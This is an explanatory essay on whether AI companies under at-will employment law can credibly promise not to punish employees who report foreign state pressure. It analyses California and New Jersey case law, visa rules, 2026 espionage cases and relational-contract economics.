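# Can at-will employers credibly promise not to punish staff who report foreign pressure?

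## The promise, the employee and the problem of believing it

A no-fault promise is an employer's promise not to punish employees who report pressure from a foreign state, either for being pressured or for reporting it. AI companies have good reason to make one, because foreign intelligence services want their secrets and an employee approached by a foreign agent usually knows about it before anyone else at the company. It is less clear whether employees can rely on the promise. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and the managers who announce a promise are often not the ones who later decide whether to keep it.

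In a hypothetical case, an engineer works at an AI company in San Francisco on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled foreign workers, which ties his right to stay to a job with an employer that sponsors him. A stranger who knows where the engineer's brother lives and works phones to say that the brother will lose his job, and perhaps his liberty, unless the engineer sends a description of how the company trains its newest model. The engineer sends nothing, but he has to decide whether to tell the company's security team. If he does, the company can warn his colleagues and watch for further attempts, but it will also know that a foreign government can pressure him through his brother.

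### At-will employment and the forms of punishment

In at-will employment, either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. It is the default in every US state except Montana, where an employer needs good cause once a probationary period is over. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, section 2922 of the Labor Code lets either party end a job that has no fixed term, on notice to the other. The law forbids dismissal for some reasons, including race, religion and national origin, but a dismissal for any other reason is lawful even when it is plainly unfair. An employer can therefore dismiss an employee who reports foreign pressure and decline to explain why.

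Dismissal is the most visible penalty, but a company can also take away access. An AI researcher can do little work without the computing cluster, the code and the model weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training). The government can force a company to remove access too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own staff, from two new models, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Less visibly, a company can withhold a promotion or give a project to somebody else. An employee can also lose equity. AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares or options that vest, which means they become the employee's property in instalments, commonly over four years. Somebody who leaves halfway through normally forfeits the rest.

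Some of these measures have an innocent explanation. A protective restriction is a limit that an employer puts on a reporter's access, travel or duties to reduce risk, not as discipline. Retaliation is harm done to an employee for making a report. The two differ in motive, which the employee cannot see, and an engineer who loses access to the newest model the week after a report has the same loss in either case.

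For a visa holder the loss is larger, because the right to live in the country depends on the job. Under a federal regulation in force since January 2017, 8 CFR 214.1(l)(2), workers in the H-1B, L-1, O-1 and several other categories may remain for up to 60 consecutive days after employment ends, or until their authorised stay runs out if that comes sooner. They may use this grace period once in each authorised period of stay and may not work during it without separate permission. The Department of Homeland Security can shorten the grace period or refuse it.

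Sixty days is not long to find a job at this level. An H-1B worker who wants to stay on that visa needs a new employer to file a petition before the period ends. The employer must first get a certified application from the Labor Department, which can take seven working days. The interviews, the offer and the lawyers' work have to fit into the remaining time. An employer that has begun to sponsor the worker for permanent residence can also abandon the sponsorship, and a new sponsor must usually repeat much of the process. If the engineer in the example finds no way to stay, he goes home to live under the government that threatened his brother.

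Permanent residents are also foreign nationals, but they keep the right to live and work in the United States after a dismissal, so their potential loss is closer to a citizen's. But a foreign state can put the same pressure on a citizen, a permanent resident or a visa holder through a brother who lives abroad.

### Approaches and prosecutions in 2026

Most of what the public knows about foreign approaches to AI staff comes from journalists and court records. On 2 December 2026 *The New York Times* published an investigation based on court records and more than 20 interviews. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that the newspaper found foreign spies were targeting the leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively, and that the threat came from Russia and Persian Gulf states as well as China.

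An engineer in Google's AI division told the *Times* that a woman approached him at a gym in New York. She said that her home town was a small one in California, not far from his own, and she later invited him to lunch close to the hotel where he was staying. He thought something was off and reported her to Google's security team, which is what a no-fault promise is meant to encourage. The team later told him that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account. IANS mentions no penalty for the engineer.

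This report was about as easy to make as such a report can be, because the woman was a stranger, the engineer had given her nothing, and all the suspicion fell on her. The engineer with the brother abroad would be reporting a weakness of his own, which he would still have after reporting it. A member of Google's security team told the *Times* that suspected honey traps (approaches through romance or sex) had nearly doubled in a year. That is one person's estimate, and it may reflect more reporting as well as more spying.

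The most prominent arrest of the year has so far led to one charge, intercepting oral communications, and none of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and former OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the authorities arrested him on 9 October 2026, four days after security cameras filmed what prosecutors say was the planting of the device. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC's coverage, reports that his lawyer wrote in a motion that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or work for a foreign government. The prosecutors replied that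 their investigation is not complete.

A magistrate judge first held Alfozan without bail, then on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and the court set a hearing for 3 December.

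Alfozan's case matters here because of the facts prosecutors used to argue for keeping him in jail. The charge has nothing to do with coercion, and he is not an example of an employee who resisted pressure and reported it. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets on which his wife and infant son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Such facts are obviously relevant to flight risk. But an employee under foreign pressure would have to tell his employer similar things about family abroad and calls from officials. An employee who had followed the case might reasonably expect his own honest account to count against him.

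Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic used the filing to warn investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join, and that people seeking jobs under false identities have already targeted the company. Such a warning is weak evidence that anything has happened, because companies list every hazard that might later prompt a shareholder lawsuit. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the same filing mentions catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Still, the company and its lawyers thought pressure on employees likely enough to disclose.

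The cases that end in conviction involve people who took part in the theft. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI infrastructure while, prosecutors said, secretly working with two technology companies based in China. OECD's *AI Trade Secret Theft and Espionage Cases Proliferate in Silicon Valley* (2026) describes other Silicon Valley prosecutions of former Google engineers, some of them accused of stealing for Iranian entities. These cases show security departments how much damage a compromised employee can do. An engineer who reports a threat, keeps his job and leaks nothing rarely gets publicity, so the public record consists mostly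 of betrayals.

The departments that would receive a report are growing fast. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI went from nine to 22 in a year. Some of Anthropic's hires fill what Constantin calls "internal risk" roles, which involve watching the company's own staff. At Google, an employee can attract the security team's attention by looking up the price of health insurance for people who leave their jobs, according to The Information's *How Google Spies on Its Employees*. Former intelligence officers may well handle a frightened engineer better than an ordinary manager would, but their job also includes finding the person most likely to leak, and an engineer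 who reports foreign pressure fits that description.

What he tells them may not stay inside the company either. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed federal agencies to partner with willing AI companies to protect the companies' technology, and IANS noted that the help offered includes personnel vetting.

There are no good figures on how many approaches go unreported. The nearest come from the defence industry, where the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency collects reports of suspicious contacts from contractors and universities that hold security clearances. In its 2026 report, which covers fiscal 2025, the agency counted roughly 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 in the previous report. Over the same period, suspicious-contact reports fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. The fall may have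 an administrative cause, and most of these organisations are not AI companies, but the figures suggest that reports can drop by almost a third while the threat, by the agency's count, grows.

### The commitment problem

Before anyone reports foreign pressure, the company wants to hear about it early and loses nothing by promising leniency. After a report, its incentives change because it now knows which employee a foreign state is pressuring.

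Some illustrative figures make the change easier to see. Suppose the security team believes the engineer completely, but puts at 1% the chance that he will one day give way, and suppose the company would then lose $500 million. Keeping him in place costs $5 million in expectation. Replacing him costs perhaps $1 million. On these numbers the company saves $4 million by breaking its word to a man it regards as honest. (Moving him to less sensitive work might achieve nearly as much for less money, which is a reason to expect lost access more often than dismissal.)

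Economists call this time inconsistency. A policy that is best to announce in advance stops being best once the other side has acted on it. The engineer can foresee this as well as the company can, so he discounts the promise before he decides whether to speak. To solve this problem, the company needs a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because breaking it later would be impossible or would leave the company worse off than keeping it.

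The calculation above leaves out two costs of breaking the promise. The first is the loss of later reports. If the company expects ten more approaches over the next few years and values early warning of each at $1 million, a dismissal that stops everyone else from reporting costs $10 million and saves $4 million. But colleagues will stop reporting only if they find out. Under at-will employment, the company doesn't have to explain the engineer's departure. He may also have signed a confidentiality agreement, and he has his own reasons not to tell people that a foreign government is threatening his family. A company that expects to keep the matter quiet can therefore break the promise and keep receiving reports from people who still believe it.

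Dismissal may also make the company less safe. The engineer leaves with much of what he knows still in his head. He has a grievance and no salary, and if he holds a visa, he may within 60 days be back in the country whose agents telephoned him. A no-fault promise would therefore be partly self-enforcing, because the company would have its own reason to keep him employed. This argument is serious but has limits. What the engineer knows today goes out of date quickly in a field that changes from month to month, while an engineer who stays keeps learning new secrets. The company could also accept the argument and still remove his access, keeping him on the payroll with nothing to do.

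The head of security, who decides whether to keep the engineer, also has her own career to think about. If she keeps him and secrets later leak, everyone will ask why. But nobody can show that she was wrong to remove him, because nobody will know whether secrets would have leaked had he stayed. She may not have written the promise, or even been at the company when the chief executive announced it. So even where the company has a strong long-run interest in keeping its word, that interest may have little effect on her decision.

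### When an employee reports

The employee's side of the problem fits into a short rule. Let p be the chance, as the employee sees it, that the company will punish a report. Let L be the loss if it does, and S the expected cost of staying silent. The employee reports if

p × L < S

or, dividing both sides by L, if p is below S/L.

As an illustration, the engineer's L might be $1.5 million, made up of $900,000 in unvested equity, $300,000 in lost earnings before and after he finds other work, and $300,000 for the cost of having to leave the country. His S might be $150,000. Half of that could come from avoiding a 5% chance that the company discovers the concealed approach and dismisses him for concealing it (5% of $1.5 million is $75,000), and the other half could be the value he puts on not facing the caller alone. S/L is then 10%, so he reports only if he believes the chance of punishment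 is below 10%.

That is a demanding standard for a promise he has probably never seen anyone test. The p in the rule is his own estimate, and the company's intentions affect it only through what he can observe. Suppose the company would punish one in 20 employees who report. If he correctly estimates 5%, his expected loss is $75,000 and he should speak. If he guesses 20%, because he has read about arrests and knows nobody who has reported and stayed, his expected loss is $300,000 and he keeps quiet. The company then loses the warning, even though it would probably have treated him well.

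Milder penalties count as well. An engineer might see only a 2% chance of dismissal, which adds $30,000 to his expected loss, but a 35% chance of losing access and prospects worth $400,000 to him, which adds $140,000. The total of $170,000 exceeds S. If he fully believed a promise never to dismiss a reporter, that would remove the $30,000 but leave the $140,000. In this example, the reduction is just enough to change his mind, but it would not be if he thought losing access was slightly more likely.

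On these figures, the visa holder's larger loss explains only a little of any reluctance to report. A citizen in the same job would not bear the $300,000 cost of leaving, so L falls to $1.2 million. But the cost of being caught in silence also falls, to 5% of $1.2 million, or $60,000. That makes S $135,000 and the threshold a little over 11%, compared with 10% for the visa holder. The gap is small because the visa holder would lose his status whether he was dismissed for concealment or for reporting. If visa holders do hold back more than citizens, the better explanation is probably that p is higher for them, because they reasonably expect more suspicion.

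Closer monitoring of staff raises S, the cost of silence, because the company becomes more likely to discover an unreported approach. Fear for the brother, which the employer can't control, can lower it. If the engineer thinks the caller would learn of a report and carry out the threat, he has reason to stay silent to protect his family, and that benefit is subtracted from S, which may then be zero or negative. In that case he stays silent even if he trusts the company entirely (p = 0), because the danger he fears comes from the foreign state. A no-fault promise can at most bring p × L close to zero. It works for employees who would report if they felt safe from their own employer, but it is unknown how many of those under threat are in that position.

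Scholars have written little on this exact question, but employment law, the economics of commitment and whistleblowing research suggest five main answers. An employer can write the promise into a contract, so that a court will make it pay for a breach. It can publish a policy, knowing that breaking it would damage its reputation with staff whose reports it will need later. It can route reports through an ombudsperson (a confidential, impartial listener outside the management line) or a body independent of the company, so that managers need not learn who was approached. Legislators can prohibit retaliation, whatever the employer promised. The fifth answer is that no private promise is enough, because owners, investors and governments can also hurt the employee and the employer's word does not bind them.

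## The case for a written contract

At-will employment is only a default, so an employer and an employee can agree to other terms. A company that wants its staff to believe a no-fault promise can therefore give up part of its power to dismiss them in a written contract that a court can enforce.

The classic statement of this view is *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984), by the legal scholar Richard Epstein. He was defending at-will employment against judges and scholars who wanted to restrict it. He argued that firms and workers mostly choose it because it is cheap and protects both sides. A worker can leave a bad boss, a firm can dismiss someone who shirks, and nobody has to pay lawyers to establish who was right. But he treated at-will employment as a default for contracts that don't mention dismissal, and he accepted that it doesn't suit every job. Where it doesn't, he thought the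 two sides should write a different term and the courts should enforce it.

A no-fault promise looks like a good candidate for a contractual exception to at-will employment. The company wants warnings that it won't get unless employees feel safe, and employees want protection that places little burden on the company as long as it keeps its word. The exception can be narrow, leaving the company free to dismiss people for everything else. AI researchers are also better placed than most workers to ask for it, since companies compete for them and negotiate their pay individually. A contract also deals directly with the commitment problem, because the company may still want to dismiss an engineer after a report but would have to pay for doing so.

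The usual reply to Epstein is that employees rarely bargain over terms they misunderstand. In the 1990s the law professor Pauline Kim surveyed unemployed workers in Missouri and found that nearly nine in ten wrongly believed it was illegal to fire someone out of personal dislike. People who think they already have a protection will not give up pay to get it. Asking about this particular protection may also hurt an applicant's chances. If he asks what happens if a foreign government threatens his family, he reveals that he thinks this could happen, and the company may prefer someone who didn't ask.

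This reply weakens the case for a contract less than it weakens Epstein's claim that at-will terms are common because they suit people. Here the company itself wants the promise to be believed, and it can offer every employee the same clause, so nobody has to ask for it. It would have to explain the clause, though, because employees who don't know that the company can fire them without a reason won't see what they are getting.

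### What California courts enforce

The at-will rule in California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) covers only jobs with no specified term, so an employer can opt out by specifying a term longer than a month. During that term, the Code's *§ 2924* (2026) lets the employer end the job only on limited grounds, such as a wilful breach of duty or habitual neglect. A company could promise that if an at-will employee reports foreign pressure, the job becomes a fixed-term one lasting, say, three years.

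The more familiar solution is a good-cause clause, which allows dismissal only for specified or fair reasons. In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the California Supreme Court described good cause as a fair and honest reason, applied in good faith, that is not trivial, capricious, pretextual or unrelated to business needs.

That definition is a problem for the engineer whose brother is under threat. If the head of security honestly believes that the engineer may one day give in, that reason is neither trivial nor a pretext, and keeping model weights secret is plainly a business need. A judge or jury could well call that good cause, so an ordinary good-cause clause may not protect him in the case he is worried about. The parties can fix this, because the California Supreme Court also confirmed that they may define the causes themselves and bind the employer more tightly in some situations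 than in others. The clause has to state that the pressure, the report and any risk inferred from either are not causes for dismissal.

Few employees have a clause like that, but a court can sometimes find an implied contract, with binding terms inferred from policies, practice and conduct. In the leading case, Daniel Foley, a branch manager at a financial data company, learned that the FBI was investigating his new boss for embezzling from a previous employer. He reported this to a vice president, who advised him to forget it. Foley had received promotions and bonuses over nearly seven years at the company, but about two months after his report it gave him the choice of resigning or being fired.

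In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988), the California Supreme Court rejected Foley's claim that his firing violated public policy but let him sue for breach of an implied promise to dismiss him only for good cause. The case had not reached trial, so the judges took his allegations as true. They said evidence of such a promise could include the employer's policies and practices, the employee's length of service, assurances of continued employment, and industry customs. Foley had alleged repeated spoken assurances and written seven-step termination guidelines. He did not have to show that he had given anything in return beyond his work.

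The same reasoning covers penalties short of dismissal. In *Scott v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co* (1995), the California Supreme Court held that an implied promise not to demote without good cause is enforceable. Two senior engineers had lost their supervisory roles and about a quarter of their pay after an internal investigation. Their employer had a detailed disciplinary policy, and one of its personnel managers testified that staff were expected to rely on it. The jury found that the company had made such a promise and awarded the men $700,000 and $625,000 for past and future lost earnings. The decision is probably the most encouraging in California law for an employee who expects to lose his role rather than his job.

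But the promise has to be definite. The judges in *Scott* accepted that a court could not enforce an employer's promise to "consider" what competitors paid, because nobody could tell when the employer had broken it. A chief executive's assurance that the company will support anyone who comes forward has the same defect.

*Guz* narrowed the doctrine further. John Guz had worked at the engineering company Bechtel for more than 20 years when it closed his six-person unit and gave the work to another office. The California Supreme Court held that long service, raises and good reviews do not by themselves create a right to stay. Bechtel's written policies might have become part of his contract, but they dealt with how the company would discipline individuals and choose people for layoff. They did not limit its freedom to abolish a unit, even if it was partly motivated by unhappiness with the unit's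 work. Guz also argued that the duty of good faith, which the law implies in every contract, required Bechtel to treat him fairly. The court held that this duty protects only the terms the parties actually agreed to.

AI companies reorganise often. If a no-fault policy covers only discipline, a company could dissolve the engineer's team a few months after he reported foreign pressure and find places for everyone except him. He might have a claim if the policy also promised fair treatment in reorganisations, but otherwise he would probably have little basis for one.

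### Disclaimers

Many employees sign away an implied contract on or before their first day. Brook Dore moved from Colorado to Los Angeles for a job at an advertising agency, which had told him it wanted a long-term fix for a client's account. He then signed a letter stating that his employment was at will and that the agency could end it at any time. The agency dismissed him two years later. In *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that the letter defeated any implied promise to the contrary. It also defeated his fraud claim, because someone who has read and signed such a letter cannot reasonably believe that the company promised him a long-term job.

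*Dore* concerned assurances made before the employee signed. An engineer who signed in 2024 and read a new no-fault policy in 2026 could argue that the later promise changed the terms of his employment. The strength of that argument depends on what he signed. Offer letters commonly provide that only a document signed by a senior officer can change at-will status, and a handbook page doesn't meet that requirement.

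An unsigned disclaimer that appears only in a handbook is weaker. Under *Guz*, a court weighs it with the other evidence, and Bechtel's disclaimer did not settle the matter because other parts of its policies set out detailed limits. The clearer and more prominent the disclaimer, the more it counts. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Preserving At-Will Employment* advises employers to repeat the at-will statement wherever other material might suggest a more permanent job. A personnel department that follows this advice will put the statement next to the no-fault promise, where it does the most harm. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The security team writes the promise, the lawyers add their usual paragraph, and the employee gets an assurance that the company may have no legal duty to honour.

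New Jersey courts treat handbooks as more binding. Richard Woolley headed an engineering section at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. According to Quimbee's *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc*, he had no employment contract, but in 1969 he received a personnel manual that allowed dismissal only for cause and after a set procedure. In 1978 the company asked him to resign because a senior manager had lost confidence in him, and fired him when he refused. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a promise in a manual can bind the company unless the manual includes a clear and prominent disclaimer.

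A New Jersey employee therefore has less to prove than a Californian. If the company gave the manual to its workforce and an ordinary reader would take it as a promise of job security, the employee does not need to assemble years of assurances and reviews. "Lost confidence" is also what a company might feel about an engineer under foreign pressure, so the rule could matter in a no-fault case. But the company can avoid the rule by adding a disclaimer to the manual. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions require an effective disclaimer to make clear, in straightforward terms, that the employer can fire anyone at any time, with or without cause. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise employers to check their codes of conduct periodically for this language. The New Jersey rule therefore mainly helps employees of companies that don't take legal advice, and a leading AI company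 probably does.

### How later managers can withdraw the promise

Even if a court accepts, despite the disclaimer, that the no-fault policy is part of the engineer's contract, the company may be able to cancel the policy.

In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell adopted an employment security policy for its managers. If a manager's job disappeared, the company would retrain and reassign anyone who still met its expectations. It promised to keep the policy in place unless a change materially affected its ability to carry out its business plan. In an explanatory note, it assured managers that this condition referred to a serious financial situation and was not an easy way out.

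By January 1990 the chief executive was warning that the policy might not survive. In October 1991 the company announced that it would end the policy on 1 April 1992, to become more flexible and compete better. It introduced a layoff programme with severance pay and improved the pensions of those who stayed. Sixty former managers sued. Fifty-two lost because they had signed releases giving up their claims, leaving eight plaintiffs.

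Pacific Bell told the trial court that it would offer no evidence that the serious financial situation had arrived. It argued instead that it could cancel a policy it had created on its own. The trial court disagreed. On appeal, the federal Ninth Circuit asked California's highest court whether an employer may end such a policy when the condition in it has not occurred.

The California Supreme Court held 4–3 in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer may withdraw a job-security policy of indefinite duration if the policy has been in force for a reasonable time, employees get reasonable notice, and the change does not interfere with vested benefits such as pensions already earned. Pacific Bell had kept its policy for about six years and given nearly six months' notice, which the court found sufficient. The Ninth Circuit then ruled for the company, ending the litigation.

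The majority reasoned that the policy was a unilateral contract, in which only one side makes a promise and the other accepts by acting. Employees had accepted the original policy by staying in their jobs, and they accepted its replacement the same way. The managers objected that a promise the company could cancel at will was no promise, but the majority replied that Pacific Bell had been bound by it for as long as it lasted. They also refused to treat job security as a vested benefit, and they thought the condition about a material change to the business plan was too indefinite to fix how long the policy would run.

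Chief Justice Ronald George, dissenting, pointed out that Pacific Bell had never called the condition unmeasurable and had conceded that it was not met. He complained that the employer would now have to keep the promise only if it wanted to. Arizona's highest court had taken a similar view the year before, in *Demasse v. ITT*. It held that once a handbook term becomes a contract, the employer needs the employee's real agreement to change it, and that continuing to work does not count as agreement. The judges worried that an employer could otherwise rewrite the terms and fire someone on the same day.

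The dissent seems to me to be beside the point for a company drafting a promise today, since the majority's rule is the law.

Under that rule, if a no-fault promise exists only in a policy, a new chief executive or head of security can wait a reasonable time and then end it for everyone by email.

*Asmus* leaves room for an engineer who reported while the policy was in force to argue that his protection became fixed when he spoke. The Pacific Bell managers had only gone on working, as they would have done anyway, while he did the specific and risky thing the company asked for and cannot take it back. The argument is good, but no California decision clearly supports it, and he would be making it after losing his job. A promise with a definite term is safer. The *Asmus* majority accepted that a contract can run until a date or an ascertainable event, so a company that promises protection for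 three years from the day of the report has much less room to cancel it.

### What a court can award

An employer can break a binding promise and owe little. In *Foley* and again in *Guz*, the California Supreme Court limited employees to contract remedies when an employer breaks a term about dismissal. Employees therefore cannot recover punitive damages, and they generally get nothing for distress.

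Contract damages are meant to put the employee where he would have been if the company had kept its word. He can claim the pay and benefits he would have earned, minus what he earned elsewhere or could have earned with reasonable effort in comparable work. The employer has to prove that such work was available. In 1970 the California Supreme Court decided that the actress Shirley MacLaine did not have to accept a part in a western after a studio cancelled her musical. For an AI engineer the deduction may be large, because another company may hire him quickly and grant him new shares.

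He also has to show how long the job would have lasted. That is difficult if the company promised only not to dismiss him for reporting, because its lawyers can argue that he was otherwise an at-will employee and that it could have dismissed him the next month for another reason. Unvested shares raise the same difficulty, and they may also lapse under the share agreement however the job ends.

Suppose a court would award the engineer $1.2 million of the $1.5 million he stood to lose, covering his equity and earnings but not the cost of leaving the country. Suppose also that he has an even chance of winning and that his lawyer takes 40% of the award. His right to sue is then worth 0.5 × 60% × $1.2 million, or $360,000, which reduces his expected loss from punishment to $1.14 million. Even under these generous assumptions, the chance of punishment below which he will report rises only slightly,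 from 10% to about 13%.

A dismissed employee would really want his job back, especially if he holds a visa, but courts do not normally order reinstatement for breach of contract. Under section 3390 of California's Civil Code, a court cannot specifically enforce an obligation to employ someone in personal service. Judges are reluctant to force people to work together after trust has gone, or to supervise the result, which is easy to understand when the job involves access to secrets. A lawsuit also takes far longer than the 60 days that a dismissed visa holder may have.

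The parties can avoid much of the argument about damages by agreeing on a sum in advance. Under section 1671 of the Civil Code, an agreed sum in a contract of this kind stands unless the party challenging it shows that it was unreasonable when the contract was made. The sum must bear a reasonable relation to the harm the parties could have expected. If its purpose is to frighten the company into performing, it is a penalty and a court will not enforce it.

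The law ties the sum to the employee's loss, but deterring the company requires a sum tied to what it gains by dismissing him. In the earlier example, a leak would cost $500 million and replacing the engineer $1 million, so the company expects to save money by dismissing him whenever it puts the chance of a leak above 0.2%. An agreed payment of $1.5 million raises the cost of dismissing him to $2.5 million and the break-even chance to 0.5%. The security team's estimate was 1%, so the company would still dismiss him and make the payment.

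Yet the same payment might be enough to persuade him to report. If he is sure of receiving $1.5 million, and that covers his loss, he no longer needs to know how likely the company is to dismiss him. The contract insures him even where it doesn't deter the company. But perhaps no sum would be enough for someone who would have to return to the country whose agents threatened his brother.

A company that wants a stronger deterrent against retaliating can promise severance instead of damages. It might agree to pay $5 million if it dismisses an employee within three years of their report for anything other than misconduct listed in the contract. The rule against penalties applies only to sums due for a breach, and this contract would allow dismissal as long as the company paid. But courts consider whether the company had a genuine choice, whatever the contract calls the payment, so careful drafting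 matters. A payment this large also tempts employees to make false reports. An engineer who hears that layoffs are coming could claim that a stranger approached them at a conference, and the company might never be able to disprove it.

### Private arbitration

Many large employers require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. This has some advantages for an employee dismissed for reporting foreign pressure. Arbitration is usually quicker than a trial, and where the employer imposed it, the main providers' rules make the employer pay nearly all the arbitration fees. The employee still pays his own lawyer unless the contract makes the company pay. Under section 1717 of the Civil Code, such a clause applies to both sides, so an employee who sues under the contract and loses may have to pay the company's lawyers.

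Arbitration has two disadvantages for the employee. He will probably see fewer of the company's internal documents, which matters when the dispute is about motive. He can also rarely appeal, so an arbitrator's mistake of law normally stands.

Arbitration also keeps the result largely out of view, since there is no public trial and usually no published decision. California requires arbitration providers to post basic data about employment cases, including the employer's name and the outcome, but colleagues couldn't tell from that data that the company had broken a no-fault promise. A company that expects to keep a breach quiet has less to fear from breaking its promise. On the other hand, the foreign state would learn from a public lawsuit that the engineer had reported its threat, and perhaps see his brother named. He may therefore be willing to bring a claim only if it is private.

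### Three wordings of the same promise

A company could make the promise in three ways. It could put a sentence in the handbook: "Nobody will be punished for reporting foreign pressure." It could give each employee a letter, signed by a senior officer, promising that for three years the company will not treat the pressure or the report as a reason to dismiss, demote or cut the pay of an employee who reports pressure, and stating that this promise overrides the at-will term in the offer letter. Or it could sign a clause under which, for three years after a report, it may dismiss the employee only for listed misconduct or persistent poor work, and must pay an agreed sum if it dismisses them for any other reason.

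The table applies each wording to the engineer who would lose $1.5 million and who signed an ordinary at-will offer letter in California.

| | Handbook sentence | Signed letter | Good-cause clause with agreed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can later managers cancel it? | Yes, after a reasonable time and on notice | Not during the three years, without his agreement | Not during the three years, without his agreement |
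| What must he prove? | That the sentence is a contract term despite his at-will letter, and that he lost his job for reporting | That he lost his job because of the pressure or the report | That the company dismissed him and no listed cause applied |
| What could he recover? | Probably nothing | Up to about $1.2 million, less what he earns or could earn elsewhere | The agreed sum, up to about $1.5 million if it is a fair forecast of his loss |

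The signed letter is a large improvement on the handbook sentence and costs the company almost nothing to produce. Its weakness is the word "because", which requires the engineer to prove the head of security's motive using evidence that the company mostly holds. Under the good-cause clause, he doesn't have to prove her motive, and the dispute is about whether he did one of the things on the list.

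A formula for the payment is better than a single figure for everybody. One year's pay plus any equity unvested on the day of dismissal tracks each employee's likely loss, so it is easier to defend as a forecast than $1.5 million for a new graduate. The payment does nothing for an engineer who keeps his title and salary but loses access to the newest model. He has lost no money on paper, so ordinary damages would be close to zero even under the signed letter. The contract would have to cover access separately to protect him, and the company will want to keep some freedom there because cutting access is sometimes the sensible response to a threat.

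## The case for published policies and reputation

Companies keep many promises that no court would enforce. A manager who tells her team that good work this year will bring bonuses next year usually pays them, even if the contract leaves bonuses to her discretion, because a team she has cheated will not work as hard again. A no-fault promise to staff who report foreign pressure might work the same way. Even if no court would enforce a promise in the handbook, the company may still keep it if the loss of trust from breaking it would outweigh the benefit.

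Economists call this a relational contract, an informal agreement that both sides keep because each wants the relationship to continue. Clive Bull gave an early formal account in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts* (1987). In his model, the employer's reputation among its own workers is enough to make it keep its promises, even without a reputation in the wider labour market. That is encouraging for security cases, because colleagues could learn how the company treated an employee who reported pressure even if the public never did.

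David Kreps argued in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) that a firm can have a reputation that outlasts its managers and everyone else who works there. An owner who plans to sell next year still has a reason to honour the firm's promises, because a buyer will pay more for a firm that people trust. Kreps also explained why firms announce broad principles instead of writing a rule for every case. Nobody can list in advance every form that foreign pressure might take, so employees need to know what principle managers will apply when something unexpected happens, and to be able to tell afterwards whether managers followed it.

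George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy added in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002) that the temptation to break an informal agreement depends on who owns what, because ownership determines what each side can take when cooperation ends. By that reasoning, an engineer is safer holding vested shares than unvested ones. Jonathan Levin showed more generally in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) that a firm can credibly promise discretionary rewards only up to the value of the future relationship, so staff should expect it to break any larger promise.

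The great advantage of a relational contract is that it can cover penalties a court can't measure. An engineer's colleagues can see that he no longer gets interesting projects or time on the computing cluster, even if a judge would have no damages to award him.

### When the company keeps its word

The argument compares a gain now with a loss later. Let G be the company's one-time gain from breaking the promise. Let V be its yearly gain from being trusted, through earlier warnings and easier recruitment. Let a dollar next year be worth d dollars to the company today.

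If staff stop trusting the company, it loses V next year, which is worth dV today, then V the year after, worth d²V, and so on. The total is

dV + d²V + d³V + …

Multiplying this total by d gives the same series without its first term. The total minus d times the total is therefore dV, which makes the total V × d/(1 − d). The company suffers this loss only if others learn of the breach. If the chance of that is q, the company keeps its word when

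G ≤ q × V × d/(1 − d)

In the earlier example, the company would save $4 million by replacing the engineer whose brother is under threat, so G is $4 million. Suppose it expects two foreign approaches a year and values early warning of each at $1 million, so V is $2 million. If d is 0.9, d/(1 − d) is 9, and the company's reputation for keeping this promise is worth $18 million. If everyone was sure to find out, breaking the promise would lose the company more than it saved. The company should keep its word as long as q is above 4/18, or about 22%.

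A supporter of the reputation view could fairly object that $2 million a year is much too low. AI companies compete for a small pool of researchers, many of them foreign nationals, and a researcher who hears that a company broke one promise may doubt what it told her about equity or the freedom to publish. If the company's whole reputation as an employer is at stake, V might be $20 million a year. Its reputation is then worth $180 million, and a chance of discovery just above 2% is enough to make it keep its promise.

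Reputation can also make a contract more effective. In the earlier example, an agreed payment of $1.5 million did not deter the company, because it was still $2.5 million better off after paying. But reputation can more easily outweigh that smaller gain. With V at $2 million, the chance of discovery needed to deter the company falls from 22% to 14%.

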